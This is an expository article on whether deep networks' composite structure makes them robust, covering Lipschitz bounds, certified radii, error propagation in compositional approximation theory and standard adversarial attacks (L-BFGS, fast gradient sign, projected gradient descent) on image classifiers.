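# Are deep networks robust because they are compositions of functions? Sensitivity to small changes in weights and inputs

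## What does it mean for a deep network to be sensitive or robust?

A deep neural network is a function built out of simpler functions, called layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Most research on robustness concerns classifiers, which output a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer.

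A network is robust if small changes to its inputs or weights leave its output roughly the same, and sensitive if they do not. Trained image classifiers are often very sensitive to certain changes in their inputs. Someone looking for a change that makes a classifier mislabel a photograph can usually find one too faint to see, and researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. This sensitivity may seem surprising because each layer on its own is a tame function. Whether a chain of tame functions must also be tame depends largely on what "small" and "tame" mean.

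### A network as a composition

Write f for the whole network and f_1, f_2 and so on up to f_K for its K layers. Then

f = f_K ∘ … ∘ f_1,

where the small circle means "apply the function on the right first, then feed the result to the one on the left". A function made this way is a composite function, and Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, call its parts constituent functions. In a standard network each part has two steps. The layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a table of weights, the weight matrix W, and adds a list of offsets. Then it applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. After that they normally stay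 fixed.

Here is a two-layer network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between "cat" and "dog". The first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),

so its weight matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the "max" is ReLU. The second layer has no nonlinearity, which is usual for the last one, and computes the scores

cat = h₁ + h₂ and dog = 10 − h₁ − h₂.

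Feed in x = (3, 1). The hidden values h are (2, 4), cat scores 6, dog scores 4, and the answer is cat.

We can perturb this network's input or its weights. An input perturbation adds a small change δ to x and leaves the weights alone. Lowering the first input from 3 to 2.4 changes h to (1.4, 3.4) and the scores to 4.8 and 5.2, so the answer is dog. A weight perturbation leaves x at (3, 1) and changes the weights. Lowering the first weight from 1 to 0.6 changes h to (0.8, 4), which gives the same scores and the same answer. In general, a weight perturbation replaces each matrix W_k with W_k + W′_k. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) allows such a change in every layer at once and limits its size in each.

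The two changes produce the same wrong answer through different arithmetic. The weight change of 0.4 was multiplied by 3, the input it acts on, and lowered h₁ by 1.2. The input change of 0.6 was multiplied by the weights on x₁, which are both 1, and lowered h₁ and h₂ by 0.6 each. Limiting the harm from one kind of perturbation therefore does not necessarily limit the harm from the other. Delattre (2025), in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, restricts the layers themselves to control sensitivity to inputs and smooths the training objective to control sensitivity to weights.

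### How large is a change, and who picks it?

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The two most common are the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and the largest change to any one coordinate. They can differ a lot. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If we scale these to lie between 0 and 1 and shift each by 0.01, the largest change is 0.01, but the Euclidean length is about 0.55. Saying that a network tolerates changes "of size 0.3" therefore tells us very little unless we know the norm.

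Definitions of robustness also differ in how the perturbation is chosen. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions, both of which start from an input, its correct label and a maximum perturbation size. The average-case score is the probability that the network's answer stays correct when the perturbation is drawn at random from a stated distribution. The worst-case score is 1 if the answer stays correct under every allowed perturbation, and 0 otherwise.

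In the cat-and-dog network, the answer at (3, 1) flips once x₁ drops below 2.5. If we draw perturbations uniformly from a disc of Euclidean radius 0.6, about 4 per cent of them flip the answer. The average-case score is therefore about 0.96, but the worst-case score is 0 because at least one allowed perturbation flips the answer.

Wang and colleagues prove that the worst-case score, averaged over inputs, cannot exceed the average-case score. They also show that searching for the most harmful noise distribution gives the worst case again if any distribution is allowed, including one that puts all its weight on a single bad point. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) includes an intermediate "semi-random" regime, in which the perturbation is the worst one within a randomly drawn set of directions.

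Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that the average-case measure is more practical for systems in benign surroundings, where it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. That seems right for noise in a camera sensor, but a low average failure rate does not protect against an attacker who searches for the 4 per cent of cases in which the network fails.

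### The Lipschitz constant and the spectral norm

The standard measure of how fast a function can change is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for the norm. The output never moves more than L times as far as the input. For a differentiable function with a single output, L is the steepest slope the function reaches anywhere.

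Most parts of a network have Lipschitz constants that are easy to look up or compute. ReLU has constant 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives 1/4 for the sigmoid, an older S-shaped nonlinearity, correcting an earlier paper's value of 1. Multiplication by a weight matrix has a constant equal to the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Adding offsets does not affect the constant. In the example, the first matrix stretches every vector by √2, about 1.41, and the second stretches by at most 2. Multiplying the two gives 2.83 for the whole network. This is the network's exact constant, but in general such a product is only an upper limit.

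### From margin to certificate

The margin is the predicted label's score minus the next highest score. At (3, 1) it is 6 − 4 = 2. With the margin and the Lipschitz constant, we can prove that every input within a certain distance of the original has the same predicted label.

Let c be the predicted label and j any other label, and let g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of c over j. The answer can change only if some lead shrinks to zero. Suppose that every one of these leads, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant at most L. A perturbation δ can then reduce a lead by no more than L‖δ‖, and since every lead was at least as large as the margin to begin with,

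g_j(x + δ) ≥ margin − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < margin/L, so no input change smaller than margin/L can alter the answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove the result in this form in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and illustrate it with a double cone. The graph of the lead starts at its present height and can fall no more steeply than the cone's sides, so it cannot reach zero before the cone does.

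In the cat-and-dog network, the margin is 2 and L = 4, so the certified radius is 0.5. The lead is 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 10, which equals 4x₁ − 10 where both hidden values are positive and is less steep everywhere else. Moving x₁ from 3 to 2.5 brings both scores to 5, so the radius could not be larger.

If the margin stays at 2 but L is 4,000, the radius falls to 0.0005. Image files usually store each colour value in 256 steps, so a single step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate is still true, but it covers no change that could occur in the file. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports that earlier certificates based on a Lipschitz constant for all inputs had the same problem, even for small networks.

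The same certificate often appears with an extra factor. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, measured by Euclidean length, the radius is margin/(√2·L), because a move of length r in the list can lower one score and raise another by r/√2 each, which narrows the gap between them by √2·r. In the example, the radius is 2/(1.41 × 2.83), which is again 0.5. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the version for the largest-coordinate norm, where the factor is 2 instead of √2.

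A small certified radius does not show that a network is fragile, because the estimate of L may be too high. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that this accounted for most of the gap between the certified radius and the smallest change an attack found that fooled the network. Their upper limit on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Using the slope near each input, rather than the steepest anywhere, would have enlarged the radius by a further factor of only 1.13, and the smallest fooling change was 1.82 times that enlarged radius. However, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that some function with the given margin and L reaches a tie at the certified distance, so these two numbers alone can never justify a larger radius.

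A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust unless we also know how quickly the margin can shrink as the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers around the same small photograph. A ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning that no smaller change to the photograph can change its classification.

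### Why continuity is not enough

The scores of standard networks are continuous functions of the input, but continuity does not ensure robustness. It means that the scores stay within any given tolerance if the input changes by a small enough amount, but it sets no minimum on that amount. For example, the function 10,000x is continuous and smooth, yet it rises from −1 to 1 when x increases by 0.0002. If negative values mean "dog" and positive values mean "cat", a change in x too small for any screen to display can change the answer.

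Having a finite Lipschitz constant is a stronger property, but it is almost as easy to satisfy. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has one. The exception is attention, the type of layer at the centre of today's language models, whose output can change by an arbitrarily large multiple of the change in its input. Even when a network has a finite constant, nobody knows its value after ordinary training.

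Even when a classifier's scores are continuous, its label is not, because it jumps where two scores tie. Any classifier with continuous scores that gives at least two different labels has such a boundary, and inputs can lie arbitrarily close to it. So no useful classifier of this kind can be robust by a fixed amount at every conceivable input.

### The claim, and what would count as a guarantee

The strongest form of the claim about composition is that a deep network should be robust to small changes in its inputs and weights because it is composed of well-behaved functions. A function is well behaved in this sense if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. On this view, a small change in the network's input stays small as it passes through each layer. A small change in a weight also has a small effect, because it only makes one of the functions slightly different.

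A defender of this claim would cite a theorem that Mhaskar and Poggio call "good propagation of errors". Take two composite functions with the same wiring, and let every constituent function of the first have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, where L can be any finite number, however large. At any point in the wiring, the difference between the two is then at most the difference between their constituent functions at that point, plus L times the difference between the inputs to those functions. Mhaskar and Poggio proved this to show that deep networks can approximate composite functions well, and they were not writing about adversarial examples.

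To test the claim, we have to state it in a form that could turn out false. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that claims about defences against attack need a threat model, which states the conditions and exactly what holds under them. Without one, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For robustness, the statement has to specify which perturbations count (to the input or the weights, in which norm, drawn at random or chosen), how large they may be, and for which inputs the result holds. It also has to specify which question is being asked. Zhao lists four that researchers ask about a single input: whether any harmful perturbation of a given size exists, how far away the nearest one is, which allowed perturbation does the most damage, and what proportion of random perturbations do harm. The first three concern the worst case.

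Attacks give upper bounds on the safe radius, and proofs give lower bounds. A successful attack at distance 0.7 shows that the safe radius is below 0.7, and a certificate of 0.5 shows that it is at least 0.5. Over a whole test set, the corresponding measures are robust accuracy and certified accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated size. Certified accuracy is the share that are classified correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to that size changes the answer. The true share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every such perturbation lies between the two. The definition of certified accuracy requires a correct classification because a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, and a misclassified input can have one too.

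Brau and colleagues also distinguish between being robust and being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even if no one can prove it. Conversely, a short formula gives the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. As stated above, the claim about composition does not specify the norm, the size or the inputs. Mhaskar and Poggio's inequality can give the size once the value of L and the number of layers are known.

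## Does building a network from well-behaved parts make the whole well behaved?

The best evidence in favour of composite structure comes from approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a formula must be to approximate a given function closely. Deep networks have a proven advantage over networks with a single hidden layer at this kind of approximation. The proof tracks how small errors in the constituent functions build up on their way to the output. A perturbation is also a small error that passes through the network, so one might hope that the same proof shows deep networks are robust.

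### Compositional sparsity

Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, call a composite function sparse if it has few constituent functions and each depends on only a small subset of the inputs. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a function of d variables as compositionally sparse if it can be built from constituent functions that each take at most c variables, where c is a small constant and the number of constituents grows no faster than some power of d.

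Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, use an example with eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) ).

The functions are arranged in a binary tree, like the matches in a knockout tournament. Four functions take two inputs each, two more each combine a pair of their outputs, and a last one produces the result.

Suppose we know only that a function of n variables has m derivatives of limited size, and we want a network that stays within ε of it at every input. A shallow network, with a single hidden layer, then needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units. No reasonable method of approximation avoids this growth, which is an example of the curse of dimensionality. For 1,000 inputs, one derivative and ε = 0.1, Poggio calculates in *A Perspective* (2026) that the network needs 10^1000 parameters.

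If the function has the tree wiring and a deep network copies it, Poggio and colleagues prove that about (n − 1)·ε^(−2/m) units are enough. The exponent contains 2 instead of n because no constituent function has more than two inputs. With eight inputs, one derivative and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs about 100 million units and the deep one about 700, ignoring constant factors. Composition can help even with only two inputs. Approximating |x² − y²| takes on the order of ε^(−2) parameters if we treat it as an arbitrary Lipschitz function of two variables, but only on the order of ε^(−1) if the network first computes the polynomial x² − y² and then takes the absolute value.

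Danhofer and colleagues prove that the class of compositionally sparse functions contains every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a computation can be written as a circuit with a polynomial number of logic gates. Each gate has only a few inputs, so the gates can serve as the constituent functions.

This breadth helps explain why deep networks can imitate so many things, but it makes compositional sparsity a poor candidate for explaining robustness. Parity, which is 1 if a list of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, is easy to compute and therefore compositionally sparse, yet changing any single bit changes the answer. The theory's proponents do not claim that compositional sparsity explains robustness. In *A Perspective*, Poggio lists its benefits as fewer parameters, easier training and better performance on new data. Danhofer and colleagues mention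 robustness only to say that answers to their open questions might help engineers design for it.

### Good propagation of errors

The saving in parameters depends on how far off the whole network is when it approximates each constituent function to within ε. The counts above leave out this question, which Mhaskar and Poggio answer with their theorem on the good propagation of errors.

Let f be the target function and g the network, with the same wiring. Pick any node v in the wiring, and call the nodes that feed into it its children, u_1 to u_s. Let e_v be the node's own error, which is the largest difference between the constituents f_v and g_v when both receive the same input. Let E_v be the accumulated error, the largest difference between the values that f and g produce at v, including whatever went wrong further down. If f_v has Lipschitz constant at most L, then

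E_v ≤ e_v + L·(E_{u_1} + … + E_{u_s}).

The proof takes two lines. Write a for the list of values that the children deliver in f, and b for the list they deliver in g. Adding and subtracting f_v(b) gives

f_v(a) − g_v(b) = [f_v(a) − f_v(b)] + [f_v(b) − g_v(b)].

The first bracket compares one function at two inputs, a and b, so it is at most L times the distance between them. That distance is at most the sum of the children's errors. The second bracket compares two functions at one input, so it is at most e_v. Applying these bounds at each node, starting from the inputs, gives a bound for the output. *An analysis of training and generalization errors in shallow and deep networks* (2018) uses an earlier induction of this kind to "lift" results about shallow networks to deep ones, and the argument takes its name from that paper.

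Only the target's constituents need a Lipschitz constant. The network's own constituents can be as jagged as they like, provided they stay within e_v of the target's. That is enough to say something about robustness. If g is within E of f at every input, then it is within E at x and also at x + δ, so

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x + δ) − f(x)| + 2E.

A network that closely approximates a robust function everywhere is therefore nearly as robust as that function. This is probably the strongest support that approximation theory can give to the idea that composition makes networks robust.

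The difficulty is that E is the largest error over all inputs, while training and testing measure the average error over a sample of them. A network can have a tiny average error and still be far off at a few rare inputs, which are the ones an attacker looks for. Mhaskar and Poggio explain that their theorem cannot simply use an average instead, because the constituent f_v receives a while its imitation receives b. These lists have different distributions, so there is no natural distribution over which to average.

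*Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) studies compositions whose constituent functions are defined on low-dimensional sets. An error in approximating one function can move a point slightly outside the set on which the next is defined, so the proof first approximates each function on a slightly larger set. The resulting networks are still only slightly larger than the network for a single constituent.

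### What L does to the errors

Whether the bound is useful depends on the size of L. A binary tree with ten levels has 1,024 inputs and 1,023 nodes. If every node has its own error of 0.001, the accumulated error at each level is at most 0.001 plus 2L times the accumulated error at the level below, because each node has two children.

If L = 0.5, the factor 2L equals 1, so each level adds 0.001 and the final bound is 0.01. If L = 1, the inherited error doubles at every level, and the final bound is 0.001 × (2^10 − 1), or about 1.02. If L = 2, the final bound is about 350.

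Simple functions reach the first two of these values. A node that averages its two inputs has L = 0.5, and a node that adds them has L = 1. If every node adds an error of 0.001 to its output, the averaging tree's final output is 0.01 too high and the adding tree's is 1.023 too high, even though the two trees have the same wiring and depth.

The value of L also depends on how we measure the distance between two lists of inputs. The calculation above adds up the children's errors. If we use the largest error instead, the averaging node has L = 1, but the bound becomes 0.001 plus L times that largest error, and after ten levels it is 0.01 again. *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each node. This can give a better bound than a single constant, because a steep node magnifies only the errors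 that reach it from below.

Approximation theorists have two ways to keep L from spoiling their results. One is to restrict the target functions. In the theorem about binary trees, Poggio and colleagues consider only constituent functions for which the maximum size of the function and the maximum sizes of its derivatives add up to at most 1. Such a function cannot enlarge the biggest error among its inputs, so each level adds at most ε to the error. The proof depends on this restriction, which the tree structure does not guarantee.

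The other way is to make each part more accurate. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives the bound for a plain chain of layers, each with an error of at most ε. The error in one layer passes through all the later ones, so the total is at most ε times a sum of products of Lipschitz constants. With 100 layers of constant 2, that sum is about 10^30. To keep this bound below 0.01, the error in each layer must be below about 10^−32. Poggio's construction can achieve this with small subnetworks that imitate logic gates, because their size depends only on the logarithm of 1/ε.

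Someone who wants robustness cannot use this second method. An approximation theorist can choose ε after finding L, but a noisy camera or an attacker determines the size of an input perturbation.

### Multiplying the layers

For an input perturbation, we compare the network with itself, so the nodes have no errors of their own and only the inputs differ. In a network of two layers with Lipschitz constants L_1 and L_2,

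‖f_2(f_1(x)) − f_2(f_1(x′))‖ ≤ L_2·‖f_1(x) − f_1(x′)‖ ≤ L_2·L_1·‖x − x′‖.

The first step uses the second layer's constant and the next step uses the first layer's. Repeating this through all K layers gives the product bound,

L ≤ L_1 · L_2 · … · L_K.

Small departures from 1 have a large effect in a long product. A layer with constant 1.1 magnifies a change by at most 10 per cent, but a hundred such layers give a bound of about 13,800. The bound for a hundred layers is 1 if each has constant 1, and about 0.00003 if each has constant 0.9.

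That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because robustness depends on L relative to the margin. Dividing the last layer's weights and offsets by 1,000 makes both L and the margin 1,000 times smaller, so every answer and every certified radius stays the same.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", calculated such bounds for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. AlexNet begins with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small tables of weights at every position in the image. Their bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. Three ordinary layers follow, with bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of all eight bounds is about 790,000.

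With L this large, the margin would have to be almost 4,500 for the certificate margin/(√2·L) to rule out harm from a single step in one colour value. Szegedy and colleagues point out that the bound already exceeds 1 in the first layer, so instability can start there. They also warn that a small upper bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. Their evidence that AlexNet is fragile came instead from successful attacks.

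Recent approximation results also use products of this kind. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) measure a network's size by a product of norms instead of by its number of parameters. This lets them prove results about networks with far more parameters than training examples. They chose a product because Lipschitz constants multiply across layers. For each layer they use the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), adjusted for the offsets. This norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so their product is also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

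For a target function of two variables that is bounded by 1 and has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the formula in Huang and colleagues' theorem gives a guaranteed error that shrinks in proportion to the product raised to the power −1/6. Making that error ten times smaller therefore requires a product a million times larger, even though the target is no steeper. Huang and colleagues do not know whether their rate is the best possible, and the networks may be much less steep than the product suggests. Still, a proof that a deep network can accurately approximate a gently sloping function does not provide a useful Lipschitz bound for that network.

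### How loose is the product?

The product bound can be far too high. Consider two layers with the weight matrices

W_1 = diag(½, 2) and W_2 = diag(2, ½),

where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But W_2·W_1 is the identity, which leaves every vector as it was. Putting a ReLU between the layers does not help the bound, because positive coordinates still come out unchanged and negative ones become zero, so the true constant is 1. Fifty such pairs in a row have a product bound of about 10^30 and a true constant that is still 1.

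The bound fails here because it assumes that every layer receives the perturbation in the direction that it stretches most, whereas W_1 stretches the second coordinate and W_2 shrinks it again. The product also does not account for ReLU blocking some changes. At almost any input, each unit is either on, and passes its change along unaltered, or off, and passes on nothing. The slope of a two-layer network is therefore W_2·D·W_1, where D is diagonal, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

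We could get a much better bound by trying every pattern of ones and zeros and keeping the steepest result. But the number of patterns doubles with each additional hidden unit, so this is possible only for tiny networks. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compare the product with four cheaper alternatives:

- The Combettes–Pesquet bound writes D as half the identity plus half a matrix Z whose diagonal entries lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying out gives many terms, and in most of them neighbouring weight matrices meet directly, so stretching and shrinking can cancel before we take a norm. For the two diagonal matrices above, it gives (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.
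- The Virmaux–Scaman bound goes through neighbouring pairs of layers and checks how well the directions that one layer stretches can line up with those that the next one stretches.
- The absolute-value bound drops the minus signs from all the weight matrices, multiplies them together and takes a single norm at the end.
- The combined bound multiplies out as Combettes and Pesquet do, then drops the minus signs and takes one norm per term. For the two diagonal matrices, it gives the correct answer, 1.

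The last two are new and work for the largest-coordinate norm but not for Euclidean length. The table shows how the bounds performed on 1,000 small networks with random weights, a network built to approximate x², and a small convolutional network trained to recognise handwritten digits.

| Bound | Random networks (average, product = 1) | x² network with six hidden layers | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
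| Product of the layers | 1 | 2,049 | 76,000 |
| Combettes–Pesquet | 0.45 | 66 | 12,700 |
| Virmaux–Scaman | 0.33 | 49 | not reported |
| Absolute-value | 0.55 | 7 | 33,600 |
| Combined | 0.29 | 1.98 | 8,200 |
| Best over all on–off patterns | 0.14 | 1.98 | too costly |

On the x² network, the product is about 1,000 times too high, while the combined bound is exact. On the random networks, the combined bound is about twice the best value. On the digit classifier, the only trained network of the three, the combined bound is nine times lower than the product. Nobody knows that network's true constant, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 8,200 is overestimate.

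These bounds also depend on how we write the network down. The digit classifier contains a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pintore and Després describe this layer in two equivalent ways, and one gives a product of 76,000 while the other gives 28 million. Similarly, if we give the x² network different weights that compute the same function, the combined bound is no longer exact and grows steadily with depth.

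Changing how a network is trained can lower the bound, as can calculating the bound more carefully. When Pintore and Després trained the digit classifier with a strong penalty on large weights, the combined bound fell from 8,200 to about 640. Accuracy was between 95 and 97 per cent, compared with 97 to 98 per cent without the penalty.

### What the parts have to supply

The product of the parts' Lipschitz constants is sometimes exactly the Lipschitz constant of their composition. The x² network uses a hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. This function is well behaved. It is continuous and depends on a single variable, and its slopes of 2 and −2 give it a Lipschitz constant of 2.

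Now feed the hat function's output back into it, and do so until there are ten copies in a row. The composite function has a slope of 2^10 = 1,024 up or down almost everywhere, and it climbs from 0 to 1 and back 512 times between x = 0 and x = 1. A change of less than 0.001 in the input can move the output from one end of its range to the other. Nothing cancels, because every copy doubles every small change it receives. (In the x² network, the later copies do no harm because it multiplies their outputs by rapidly shrinking weights.)

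A classifier does not need a bound on its slopes everywhere, since only its behaviour near realistic inputs matters. Such a bound can also conflict with the data. If two images of different classes are 0.25 apart and a score has to go from 0 to 1 between them, the slope must reach at least 4 somewhere. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines robustness locally. Under this definition, a network is α-robust with radius r on a set of inputs if it magnifies every perturbation of those inputs smaller than r by a factor of at most α.

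They then show how to obtain this layer by layer. Suppose the first layer magnifies perturbations smaller than r by a factor of at most α_1. Those perturbations are smaller than r·α_1 when they reach the second layer, so the second layer has to behave well only within that distance of the points it normally receives. If it magnifies such perturbations by at most α_2, the third layer has to behave well only within r·α_1·α_2, and so on. The whole network is then robust with radius r, and its factor is the product of all the α's. For example, with three layers of factor 0.8 and r = 0.5, the layers have to behave well within distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32, and the whole network has a factor of about 0.51.

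This is a more realistic condition than a global Lipschitz constant, but the proposition assumes that every factor is at most 1, so no layer may magnify a small perturbation of the inputs that matter. This is hard to check for a trained network. Lassance and colleagues estimated the factor for whole networks from 100 training images and 1,000 draws of random noise, but random draws can easily miss the direction in which a network is most sensitive.

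Both theorems assume that the parts are well behaved. Mhaskar and Poggio assume a value of L, and Lassance and colleagues assume factors of at most 1. Neither result derives these numbers from the network being a composition, so good propagation of errors passes on whatever robustness the constituent functions already have but does not create any. For example, ten hat functions in a row have the same wiring as ten copies of the function that returns its input unchanged, but the first chain magnifies a small change about a thousandfold and the second does not change its size. Layers can also cancel each other's stretching, as the two diagonal matrices do, but that depends on the particular weights.

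## How small a change to an input defeats a trained network?

The layers of a trained network may cancel or compound each other's stretching, depending on its weights, so the question needs an experiment. The usual experiment is an attack, a search for an adversarial example close to an image that the network classifies correctly. Szegedy and colleagues ran such attacks in the same paper as their Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet, which were too large to answer this question. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

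### Searching for the nearest mistake

Let x be an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and let l be a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the shortest change r for which the network gives x + r the label l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly. The label jumps at the boundary and stays constant everywhere else, so it gives no hint about which direction leads to l. They therefore solved an easier problem:

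minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel value still between 0 and 1.

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and it is small when the network strongly favours l. Unlike the label, it changes gradually with the input, so its slope indicates how to adjust the input. The number c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. Szegedy and colleagues searched over c for a small change that still produced l, using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows slopes downhill. The method may have missed a smaller change, so their distances are only upper limits on the smallest change needed.

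They first tested networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Two networks with two hidden layers each had error rates of about 1.6 per cent on ordinary test digits. An average distortion of about 0.06 was enough to bring their accuracy down to zero. (Distortion here is the square root of the average squared change per pixel, so 0.06 corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 1.7.)

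Random noise had to be far larger to do comparable damage, because it rarely lines up with the directions in which a network is most sensitive. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in these two networks, and a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of about 5 per cent. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 1, the digits were hardly readable, yet 51 per cent of the answers were still correct. That noise is about 16 times as large as the changes that made every answer wrong.

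An even smaller change fooled AlexNet, which classifies colour photographs. The average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 colour steps. In the examples that Szegedy and colleagues printed, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

They also attacked classifiers with no hidden layers, which compute each score as a weighted sum of the pixels. Fooling one of these took an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as for the deeper networks. A heavy penalty on large weights raised this to 0.14, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary digits from 7.4 to 20 per cent. Since single-layer classifiers have adversarial examples too, stacking layers cannot be the only cause.

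### Changes that fool several networks

An adversarial example might fool a network only because of how that particular network was trained. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks of different widths on the first half and one on the second, then gave each network the adversarial examples made for the others.

The smallest successful changes did not transfer well between the halves. They caused error rates of 5 to 8 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for random noise of the same size. A change that only just carries an image over one network's boundary can easily fall short of another's. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes in the same direction to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while random noise of that size still caused error rates below 3 per cent.

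The networks had therefore learned some of the same weaknesses from different images. An attacker can exploit this by training a substitute network, finding inputs that fool it, and trying them on a target whose weights are secret.

### One step along the gradient

The L-BFGS search is slow because it evaluates the network many times for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an attack that needs only one gradient calculation per image.

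"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al., 2015) starts from a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when we add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. With n weights of average magnitude m, the total rise is ε·m·n. For example, an image with 3,072 values, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.01 gives a rise of about 3. With twice as many values and the same ε, the rise would be about 6.

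A deep network is not linear, but we can treat it as if it were linear near the image under attack. Their fast gradient sign method does this in three steps:

1. Compute the network's loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find the slope of the loss with respect to each input value. This is the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.
3. Move every input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

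Writing J for the loss, θ for the weights and y for the correct label, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓ stands for the list of slopes, called the gradient, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0.

In the cat-and-dog network, cat's lead near (3, 1) is 4x₁ − 10. The loss for "cat" grows as this lead shrinks, so the loss has a negative slope in x₁ and zero slope in x₂. With ε = 0.6, the method moves the input to (2.4, 1), and the network's answer changes to dog. Both hidden units stay on throughout the move, so the lead's slopes do not change and no other perturbation within the limit would lower the lead further.

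Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 per cent. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the digits. A change of 0.25 is visible, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily. On a photograph from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 kinds of object, ε = 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time, classified it.

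*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that this single-step attack produces an error rate of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for values of ε from 2 to 32 colour steps. Making the change sixteen times larger thus added at most six percentage points, probably because slopes measured at the original image become a poor guide farther away from it.

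### Many steps, and training against them

The remedy is to take small steps and measure the slopes again after each one. This attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats

δ_new = clip( δ_old + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ_old), y)) ),

where L is the loss, α is the step size and "clip" cuts every coordinate back to the allowed range. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a limit of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 when they train networks. Ten steps in the same direction would carry a pixel value 20/255, well past the limit, so the attack has room to change course when the slopes do.

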